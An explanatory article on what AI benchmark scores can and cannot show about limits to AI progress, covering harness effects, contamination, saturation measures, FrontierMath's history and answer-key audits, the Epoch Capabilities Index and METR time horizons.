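# Can AI benchmarks show where AI progress will stop, and can claims about creativity or generalisation be tested?

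## What a benchmark score is, and three meanings of "AI will stop improving"

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks cover school mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, puzzle games and much else, and people mostly rely on their results when arguing about how fast AI is improving. Those who expect it to stop improving tend either to extend a curve of results until it flattens or to name something they think AI systems lack, such as creativity or the ability to generalise, and conclude that this limits how far the systems can improve. Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, which produce text and computer code one small piece at a time and are used in products such as ChatGPT.

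### How a benchmark works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well AI systems read railway timetables. She writes forty questions, each with a small timetable and a request such as "What is the latest train from Aston that reaches Corby before 14:00?", and records the right answers. Her scoring rule gives one point for the exact time and nothing for anything else. One system gets thirty questions right, scoring 75%, and another gets thirty-two right, scoring 80%. If no system has done better so far, 80% is the frontier score, the best that any system has reached.

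*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) splits any such test into three choices: which items to put to the system, how to score each answer, and how to combine the scores into one number. Usually the tester uses every item, marks each answer 0 or 1, and takes the mean:

accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₄₀) / 40

The same answers would have produced a different score if the researcher had chosen to give half a point for a time within five minutes of the right one.

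A score on forty questions also depends a good deal on luck. For a system that would get 75% of such questions right in the long run, the standard error on a forty-question test is about 7 points, so scores of 80% and 75% are weak evidence that one system reads timetables better than the other. Real benchmarks are often larger, though not always by much: GPQA-Diamond, a well-known multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, describes a trial that varied only the wording of the instructions and a setting for randomness. One model's average moved between 74% and 80%, and the testers could not distinguish that spread from chance.

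### The software around the model

To test a language model, someone has to write software that sends it the question, gives it any tools, records what it has done so far, decides how many attempts it gets and picks the final answer out of its text. Researchers call this software the harness, or scaffold. In the timetable test, suppose the marking program rejected four of the first system's ten wrong answers because they were written in the form "2:15 pm" and the answer key had "14:15". Fixing the program would raise the score from 75% to 85% without changing the model.

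The harness matters more on longer tasks because it has more to do. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark on which a system has to repair faults in real software projects. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness, or scaffold, moves the score on it by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Under one common harness, the six leading models all scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 55.4% in a different harness, a gain about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six. Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to long, many-step tasks and to models of similar strength. That seems right, because the harness has little to do on a short question, and where one model is far stronger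 than another, that difference will decide the result.

A benchmark score also depends on the computer used for the test. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran a benchmark of command-line tasks six times with the same model, harness and tasks, varying only the test machines' limits on memory and other resources. Success rates rose as the limits loosened.

The largest published effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play grew too long. When OpenAI's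 engineers kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

A developer has an interest in a finding like that, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since measured a similar effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a later model scores 62.7% on the Standard harness, where it keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% on a harness that preserves its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize publishes both scores, and neither is the model's "true" score, because the Standard harness compares all developers' models under the same minimal conditions, while the other gives each model the memory features its developer built for it.

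Many news reports, however, compared the 99.9% with an earlier 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects coverage by TNW and other outlets, points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous but smaller than those reports suggested. A score describes one system on one task set with one harness, so a curve through scores from different harnesses can bend up or down for reasons unrelated to the models.

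### Training data and held-out tests

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, and training is the process that sets them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than a hundred independent experts helped to write, describes the stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text and other material. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation slightly more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it on selected examples of good answers, rewarding answers that people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, rewarding answers that a program can check. "Training data" therefore includes the model's own attempts at problems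 and the rewards for them, as well as text that people wrote.

A held-out test consists of tasks that were not in the training data. If the forty timetable questions and their answers circulate on the web, the developers of a later model may include them in its training data, and that model could then score 100% by recalling the answers, without being able to read a timetable. The presence of test items, or close variants of them, in training data is called contamination. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers neither track nor disclose it.

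Testers can guard against contamination by keeping the tasks secret or by using tasks newer than the model. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses newer tasks, giving a model credit only for exactly recovering results newer than its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) applies the same idea to biology. Models that did very well on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of established knowledge, did much worse on questions about findings newer than their training data. This may be because the models retrieve knowledge well but derive it badly, or because questions at the edge of biology are harder, for people too. The two tests are too different for a comparison between them to distinguish these explanations.

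### Performance and capability

Even a clean score on a held-out test records performance, meaning what a system did on those tasks under those conditions. Capability is what the system could do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call this "competence" and define it as a system's capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Good performance and competence can each occur without the other, as when a student passes a test by cheating or fails it out of anxiety despite knowing the subject.

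They complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction, discounting successes and taking failures at face value. They describe an experiment by Hu and Frank, who asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Hu and Frank also compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the two sentences, without asking the question. The models often did better on this second measure, so some of the failures came from the difficulty of answering a question about grammar rather than from not knowing the grammar.

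In another case, people had handled sentences with deeply nested clauses better than language models, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Lampinen's argument is convincing because he removed the obstacle and the scores went up. Without such a test, this kind of argument is easy to abuse, since anyone can blame a failure on some unnamed obstacle.

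Researchers mostly report results as if a score and a capability were the same thing, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Whether a test measures the quality it is named after is a separate problem. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), by contrast, treats its scores only as observed performance. Treating a score as a capability can also make systems look more capable than they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which an AI agent wrote working code that still needed a lot of human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before it could be used in a real project.

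*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that, as a general rule, a single test result, pass or fail, does not establish whether a system has a capacity. An uncontaminated success does show that the system can do that particular task some of the time, whereas a failure shows only that it did not do the task with that harness on that day. Forecasts that infer limits from test results therefore rely on the weaker kind of evidence, because they infer those limits from failures.

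### Plateau, ceiling and impossibility

"AI will stop improving" can be a claim about dates, about levels or about kinds of task, and different observations would contradict each.

A plateau is a period in which measured capability stops rising or rises much more slowly, whatever the cause. For example, someone might predict that a named measure will grow at less than half its present rate from the start of 2028 to the end of 2029. Growth at the present rate through those two years would contradict the prediction, but a recovery in 2031 would not. The cause could be a shortage of chips or investors becoming less willing to fund AI, so a plateau need not reflect a limit in the systems themselves.

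A ceiling is a level of capability that a given kind of system can never pass. If even one system of that kind ever exceeds the level without contamination, the claimed ceiling is false. Fast progress below the level is not evidence against a ceiling. A long flat stretch does not establish one either, because a shortage of money would produce the same pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut their investment if revenue disappoints, and calls the result a potential "ceiling" on progress. In that scenario, computing power would grow more slowly and progress would depend more on better algorithms, but investment could return, so the result would be a plateau rather than a ceiling.

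An impossibility claim states that a given kind of system will never do a given kind of task. One success contradicts it, provided people agreed beforehand which tasks and systems count. Repeated failures under varied conditions can make the claim more likely, but cannot prove it. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the systems of its time. It lists things that most experts agree AI cannot do, such as independently carrying out projects that take several days and solving mathematical problems that require novel insight. Its evidence dates from before December 2025, so a later system that did these things would make the list out of date but would not contradict it.

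The timetable test shows how the three claims connect. Suppose that language models could never handle a journey that runs past midnight, and that ten of the forty questions involve one. This impossibility would create a ceiling, because no language model could score above 75%, and the ceiling would lead to a plateau, because the frontier score would eventually level off at or below that level. We can't infer the reverse, because a frontier score could also stick at 75% if the answer key had ten mistakes, the harness cut long timetables short, or developers weren't interested in timetables. The impossibility also wouldn't limit scores on a test that had no journeys past midnight.

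### A claim that combines all three

A common argument about the limits of AI is that language models only remix their training data, so their progress will level off below human experts. This wording is a composite, but published versions come close to it. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) describes any apparent reasoning in a language model as "a recapitulation of patterns in the training data", and treats this and several other constraints as a "ceiling" on what such models can do in empirical science.

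"Only remix" is an impossibility claim, meaning that language models will never do anything that requires more than remixing. "Level off" predicts a plateau, and "below human experts" sets a ceiling. The word "so" presents the plateau and the ceiling as consequences of the impossibility. In the timetable example, that inference worked only because ten known questions required the impossible thing. Here, someone would have to show that the work of human experts requires more than remixing, and how much of it does.

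The sentence also leaves out the details an observer would need to contradict it. It gives no date, so after each further year of progress its defender can expect the levelling off a little later. It doesn't define the level, since "human experts" might mean the average professional or the best in the world, on an examination or over a career. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems already match or exceed expert performance on standardised tests in a range of subjects, but a defender can answer that examinations are not what experts do for a living. The sentence doesn't specify a task either, so if a model produces a new proof, somebody can call it a remix of old ones. The term "language models" is also vague, since the speaker may or may not have meant to include a model that trains on its own graded attempts at problems and works inside a harness with a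 code interpreter and a memory.

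## What a saturated benchmark shows, and what it leaves open

Benchmark scores have to flatten as they approach the maximum, even if AI systems keep improving. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (April 2023) described a review of more than fifty benchmarks, and scores on most of them had barely changed in a year. The best accuracy on ImageNet, a test of recognising what a photograph shows, was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. Vanessa Parli, who sits on the committee that steers the review, concluded that researchers probably needed new and more comprehensive tests, which was a better interpretation of the flat scores than that AI had stopped improving.

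### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top systems are too close to tell apart statistically and score near the highest level attainable, as when five systems all score 97%. It calls a benchmark stagnated when the top systems are just as close but score well below that level, as when all five score 30%. Stagnation can come from a noisy test, faulty questions or a weakness that all current models share, and it can end when a new kind of model arrives.

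Their definition leaves out human performance. People's scores are often missing or badly measured, and a test can still separate models after they have all passed the human level.

To measure how closely the top systems bunch together, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, both as fractions, on a test with n items:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

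S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. R is the actual gap divided by SE. S, the saturation index, is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to SE and close to 0 when it is large. Akhtar and colleagues count an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

The formula uses n^α where the textbook version uses n. Akhtar and colleagues set α = 0.5, so a test with 400 items counts as if it had only 20. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the textbook value, α = 1, the standard error on the largest benchmarks would be so small that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

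The choice of α can decide whether a benchmark is rated as highly saturated. Suppose the best system scores 95% and the fifth-best 92% on 400 items. With α = 0.5, SE is √(0.1211 / 20), or about 0.078. The gap of 0.03 is 0.39 standard errors, and S is 0.86, which is high saturation. With α = 1, SE is √(0.1211 / 400), or about 0.017. The same gap is 1.72 standard errors, and S is 0.05, which is low. S changes this much because it falls exponentially as R² grows, and R² is proportional to n^α. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 therefore multiplies R² by √n, which is 20 here.

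Both answers have problems. Four hundred questions carry more information than twenty, so α = 0.5 overstates the noise; Akhtar and colleagues chose it to make benchmarks of very different sizes comparable. But α = 1 also gives a strange result. The index puts a gap of 1.72 standard errors in the low category, even though it falls short of the 1.96 usually required to reliably separate two systems. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although both systems answered the same questions. Comparing their answers question by question would usually detect smaller gaps.

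When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, the ranking of benchmarks stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The index is therefore decent evidence that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but poor evidence of how many benchmarks are saturated.

It also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The formula uses the best score so far in place of an independent estimate of the highest attainable score. If the top systems scored 32% and 30% on the same 400 items, S would be 0.98, higher than for the systems at 95% and 92%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a tight cluster of low scores does not mean that models have solved the task.

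### What sixty benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, taken mostly from widely cited papers and from 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Each benchmark had to have clear scoring rules and reasonably current results. A team of 23 researchers recorded each one's age, size, format and other properties. With α = 0.5, 29 of the 60 had an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Since the selection favours benchmarks that developers like to report, the share with such high values could be quite different among benchmarks in general.

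Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were highly saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the difference is not statistically significant. In a regression that included all the recorded properties, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep optimising for a fixed target until their systems converge on it, though they say their data don't establish the cause.

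The finding about size follows partly from the method. Because n appears in the formula for SE, a longer test gets a lower S from the same scores. The advice to build larger tests is still sound, since a larger test can detect smaller differences, but the regression adds little to what the formula already implies.

The study found no detectable benefit from keeping test items private, and it advises designers not to rely on secrecy alone. That may be good advice, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true rate among private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study would therefore probably have missed even a large benefit from secrecy.

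### FrontierMath from 5% to 97.6%

Because benchmarks saturate, people track progress through a series of them. The clearest series is in mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that OpenAI's researchers celebrated in 2021 when a model scored 55% on a test of primary-school word problems, on which children aged nine to twelve had scored 60%. By 2023 that test was easy for OpenAI's best model.

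The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) describes the next benchmark, FrontierMath, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI and more than sixty mathematicians released this set of unpublished problems in November 2024 because the older tests no longer separated the leading models. Those models solved less than 2% of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest ones might remain beyond AI for several years.

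Epoch AI added a harder level, Tier 4, in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems. Each did a few weeks of research and condensed the result into a question whose answer a program can check. Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when the benchmark launched. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems that Epoch AI had kept unpublished, or 13%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gives later scores of 19% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

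In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the problem set with a corrected version. On that version GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, 2026). In September OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The same model solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and 量子位 reports that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

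The corrected version has 41 unpublished problems, so a score of 97.6% means 40 correct answers. A better model could improve on that by only one problem, which meets one half of Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation. It is less clear whether the test meets the other half, that the top systems are too close to tell apart. 量子位 reports 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With those two scores, Astra's at the top and GPT-5.5's at the bottom, S is only about 0.2 even with α = 0.5. Other models may have narrowed the spread, but on these four scores, Tier 4 has almost no room left for improvement while its top systems can still be told apart.

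### From a saturated test to an acquired ability

The common inference from "the benchmark is saturated" to "AI has acquired the ability" holds only if the test requires the ability, the models did not see the items in training, the answer key is right, and the scores being compared come from comparable harnesses. Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation may show real mastery on a well-designed, valid test. But each condition can fail, as recent audits of two prominent benchmarks show.

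FrontierMath marks only the final answer, so a model can score without doing what a mathematician would call solving the problem. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved only three of its problems across all their attempts, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't properly justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. His comparison is much better evidence of mathematical ability than the mark, but it covers only one problem. The Decoder reports that several mathematicians also read GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions and were mostly positive, though some found parts of the explanations imprecise.

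A valid test of one ability may also reveal little about others. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company's analysis of the launch, points out that OpenAI's tables show Astra scoring 97.6% on Tier 4 but coming last on Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of specialist questions from many subjects.

Contamination is a concern with FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for it and can see 28 of the 48 original unpublished Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If OpenAI's models owed their scores to that access, they should do better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the withheld 20, and Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant. Of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved at least once, five were among the withheld 20. Anthropic has no such access, and Claude Fable 5 still reached 88%. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain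 most of the rise, although publishing Astra's scores on the two sets separately would give better evidence than results from earlier models.

Other benchmarks have done less well in such checks. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking flaws in software. Astra scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws, according to noze. The score could have dropped because Astra knew the old flaws from training, but the new flaws might also be harder.

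### Audits of the answer keys

A benchmark's answer key can contain errors, as FrontierMath's did. 量子位 says that OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems and had mathematicians check them one by one. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says the June update addressed errors in 42% of the whole set. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected twelve problems and removed seven, leaving 43, of which two are public examples.

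So 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems were faulty. If every fault had caused the grader to reject a right answer, a mathematician who never made a mistake would have scored 62%. Models were still well below that level when Epoch AI started its review. If they had reached it a year before the review, their scores might have levelled off around 60%, and people could have cited the flat curve as evidence of a limit in the models. A small example of this came in January 2026, when Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one Tier 4 problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved that problem, so their scores had to go up.

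The correction also makes scores harder to compare over time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that the ranking of models stayed similar but all scores went up. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old version, or 18 out of 48 problems. If it had failed all seven of the problems that Epoch AI removed, removing them would raise its score to 18 out of 41, or 44%, before counting any answers that the corrected key newly accepts. The rise from 38% to GPT-5.5's 75% therefore reflects both a better model and the corrections to the test.

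SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair faults in real software, had flaws that both understated and overstated their skill. OpenAI published an audit of it in February 2026, and Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings as a case of a plateau caused by the test. Many of the tasks that models kept failing had checking programs that rejected working repairs. Scores also increasingly reflected how much of the relevant code models had seen in training, so part of the apparent growth in skill came from familiarity with that code.

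The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all ones that models often failed, and found faulty checks in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In the worst case, a system that repaired everything correctly could have scored only about 84%. A score well above that may mean that the model remembers the original repairs, since it passed checks that reject other correct ones.

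### Attempts, budgets and harnesses

The FrontierMath scores also come from different harnesses. In November 2025 Epoch AI noticed that models were increasingly reaching their text limit before they could finish, so it raised the limit tenfold and reran only some recent strong models. Earlier low scores were partly due to the limit. For GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI's staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website because the usual connection was unreliable. The 97.6% for Astra is OpenAI's own figure. When OpenAI's figures for earlier models differed from Epoch AI's, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different subset of problems. These differences don't make 97.6% wrong, and it is hard to believe that a harness accounts for most of the rise from 5%.

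The claim that AI has solved every problem in Tier 4 is also weaker than it sounds, because it counts a problem as solved once any model has solved it in any attempt. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six, so it solved eight in total. The score of six is more relevant to someone who can run the model only once.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

When the test is valid and clean, a high score supports a lower bound on the system's ability. A score of 40 out of 41 puts that bound at roughly 87%, because a system with a lower long-run success rate on such problems would do that well less than one time in forty. The bound covers problems like those in Tier 4, which mathematicians had already solved and condensed into questions with a checkable answer, but not problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that Astra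 scored 3% on a newer benchmark of 68 such unsolved problems.

A low score supports only an upper bound on what the tested systems did under the tested conditions, and that bound no longer applies once either changes. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher tried to estimate such a bound by running GPT-5 on the problems 32 times and counting how many it solved at least once. The total grew more and more slowly and seemed to be approaching a limit below 50%. Adding every available run of every other model raised it to 57%, and he guessed that even unlimited runs of all the models would leave it below 70%.

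By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was scoring 87% on Tiers 1–3 of the corrected FrontierMath. The estimate was about the models of its day and had the word "today's" in its title, so this score doesn't refute it. But treating 70% as a ceiling for language models would have been a mistake. The estimate also predates the audit, and Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. Some problems that seemed out of reach probably had the wrong answer in the key.

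Neither bound shows where AI progress will stop. The test has 41 problems, so no model can score more than 41. If the next five models all solve every problem, the curve will be flat whether models have stopped improving or have become ten times better at mathematics. A low score doesn't show how much further models will improve either. The 5% score at the launch of Tier 4 was compatible with models stalling at 10% and with what actually happened.

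### Running out of upper bounds

Upper bounds have a practical use even though they are temporary. AI companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it fails tests of dangerous abilities, which they can't do with a saturated test. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that had ruled out a higher risk level for earlier models, so Anthropic fell back on asking sixteen of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. They said no, and may well have been right, but outsiders have reason to be wary of a company's survey of its own staff.

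Testers can respond to saturation by writing harder tests, but these quickly get expensive. GPQA, the graduate-level science test, cost about $100,000, which many academics considered a lot at the time. Suppose testers want fifty new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, and want two people to attempt each one to gauge its difficulty. That requires 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. A million dollars is not much for a company that trains these models, so cost alone won't stop it from testing them. Time may be the tighter constraint, since models could saturate the new tasks before testers finish preparing them.

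Problems that nobody has solved avoid some of this, because they need no human baseline and leave plenty of room for scores to rise. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI systems the same 68 problems and a budget of $300 per problem, so Astra's 3% is an upper bound at that price and might rise with a larger budget. Because of contamination, each problem works properly only once, but testers can compare several models fairly by giving them a new batch on the same day.

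The harder limitation is that the problems ask for formal proofs. A computer can check these, and searching for one is more like playing chess or Go than like most people's work. A model could fail all 68 problems and still be able to do a great deal of damage or useful work elsewhere. Giving it a real job that someone needs done anyway may be a more informative test of those abilities. Such trials can take months, though, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results are in.

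## Scales that combine many tasks: capability indices and time horizons

AI systems came close to the maximum score on FrontierMath Tier 4 within fourteen months, too quickly for the benchmark to show a long-run trend. Easier benchmarks can't show one either, because current systems all get nearly full marks on them, and every older system would score zero on harder ones. Researchers have therefore built scales that combine tasks of very different difficulty, so that they can add harder tasks without starting a new scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per system. The time horizon expresses a system's ability as a length of human working time. Neither scale has a maximum score, so they are the obvious place to look for a plateau.

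### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They assume that each AI system has a capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Together these predict the system's score:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a fraction between 0 and 1. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores are close to 0% far below that level and close to 100% far above it, and extra capability raises the score most around 50%. The slope is steeper when the questions are closer in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a system from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all.

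Suppose two timetable tests, one easy and one hard, each have forty questions and a slope of 1. A system from 2023 took only the easy test and got 29 questions right. A system from 2025 took only the hard test and also got 29 right. A third system, from 2024, took both and got 38 right on the easy test and 5 on the hard one.

Solving the formula for C − D gives the natural logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones. If the easy test has difficulty 0, the 2023 system has a capability of ln(29/11), or about 1, and the 2024 system has ln(38/2), or about 3. On the hard test, C − D for the 2024 system is ln(5/35), or about −2, so that test's difficulty must be about 5. The 2025 system got the same score on the hard test as the 2023 system got on the easy one, so its capability is about 1 unit above the hard test's difficulty, or 6. That puts it about 5 units ahead of the 2023 system, although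 the two never took the same test. The formula also predicts that the 2023 system would get about one question right on the hard test, which somebody could check.

The weak point is the 2024 system, which is the only link between the easy and hard tests. One more right answer on the easy test, 39 instead of 38, would have raised its estimated capability by 0.7, to about 3.7. The estimates for the hard test and the 2025 system would have risen by the same amount.

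Ho and colleagues had many more links, with 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. A program adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Only differences between capability and difficulty affect the prediction, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues gave an older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch AI's public index rescales these values so that GPT-5 is at about 150.

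The method is close to item-response theory, a set of statistical techniques that exam designers use to estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty from the same answers. Exam designers usually know how each person answered each question, but Ho and colleagues often had only a model's total score on a benchmark, so they treated the whole benchmark as one question. The result therefore depends partly on how tasks are grouped into benchmarks, since splitting a benchmark in two would roughly double its influence.

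One number per system is a simplification. For example, Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that involves images. Still, for benchmarks with more than forty scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Those scores were used to fit the formula, so predicting data left out of the fit is a better test. When Ho and colleagues used capability to predict time horizons, which were not part of the fit, it accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

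### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, given only examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

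METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of their successful times. For tasks without a usable human time, researchers estimated one. Each AI system then attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. A logistic regression fits this curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

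Here t is the time people take to do the task, and the regression fits h and β separately for each AI system. The formula is almost the same as Epoch AI's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. But a task's difficulty here comes from timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the scores of AI systems.

When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. An 80% success rate means four successes for every failure, so β(log h − log t) has to equal log 4. Solving for t gives

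80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For a system with an h of two hours and a β of 0.8, the 80% horizon is about 21 minutes, and the predicted success rate is 64% on one-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though AI systems usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

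The human times also come from people new to the project. When METR timed repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A two-hour task might therefore take an experienced employee less than half an hour.

### How fast the scales have risen

Ho and colleagues found that frontier systems gained 0.55 units of capability a year (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67). Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025 (interval: 166 to 240 days).

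METR has since expanded its suite to 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks and a mostly overlapping set of systems, the doubling times were 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so the estimate depends partly on which tasks METR includes. Estimates for individual systems are much less certain than the trend. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

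Epoch AI's capability index rises roughly linearly and METR's time horizon rises exponentially, but they show much the same progress. In Ho and colleagues' conversion, each unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40, so a steady gain of 0.55 units a year makes the horizon about 7.6 times longer each year, doubling it roughly every four months. People might therefore call the same progress steady or explosive depending on which measure they see.

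Both scales also suggest that progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the index rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. However, their method for detecting such changes found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI ran a more careful test on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a combined score on mathematics benchmarks, and a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2. Its researchers fitted eight candidate curves to the earlier part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the later part, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

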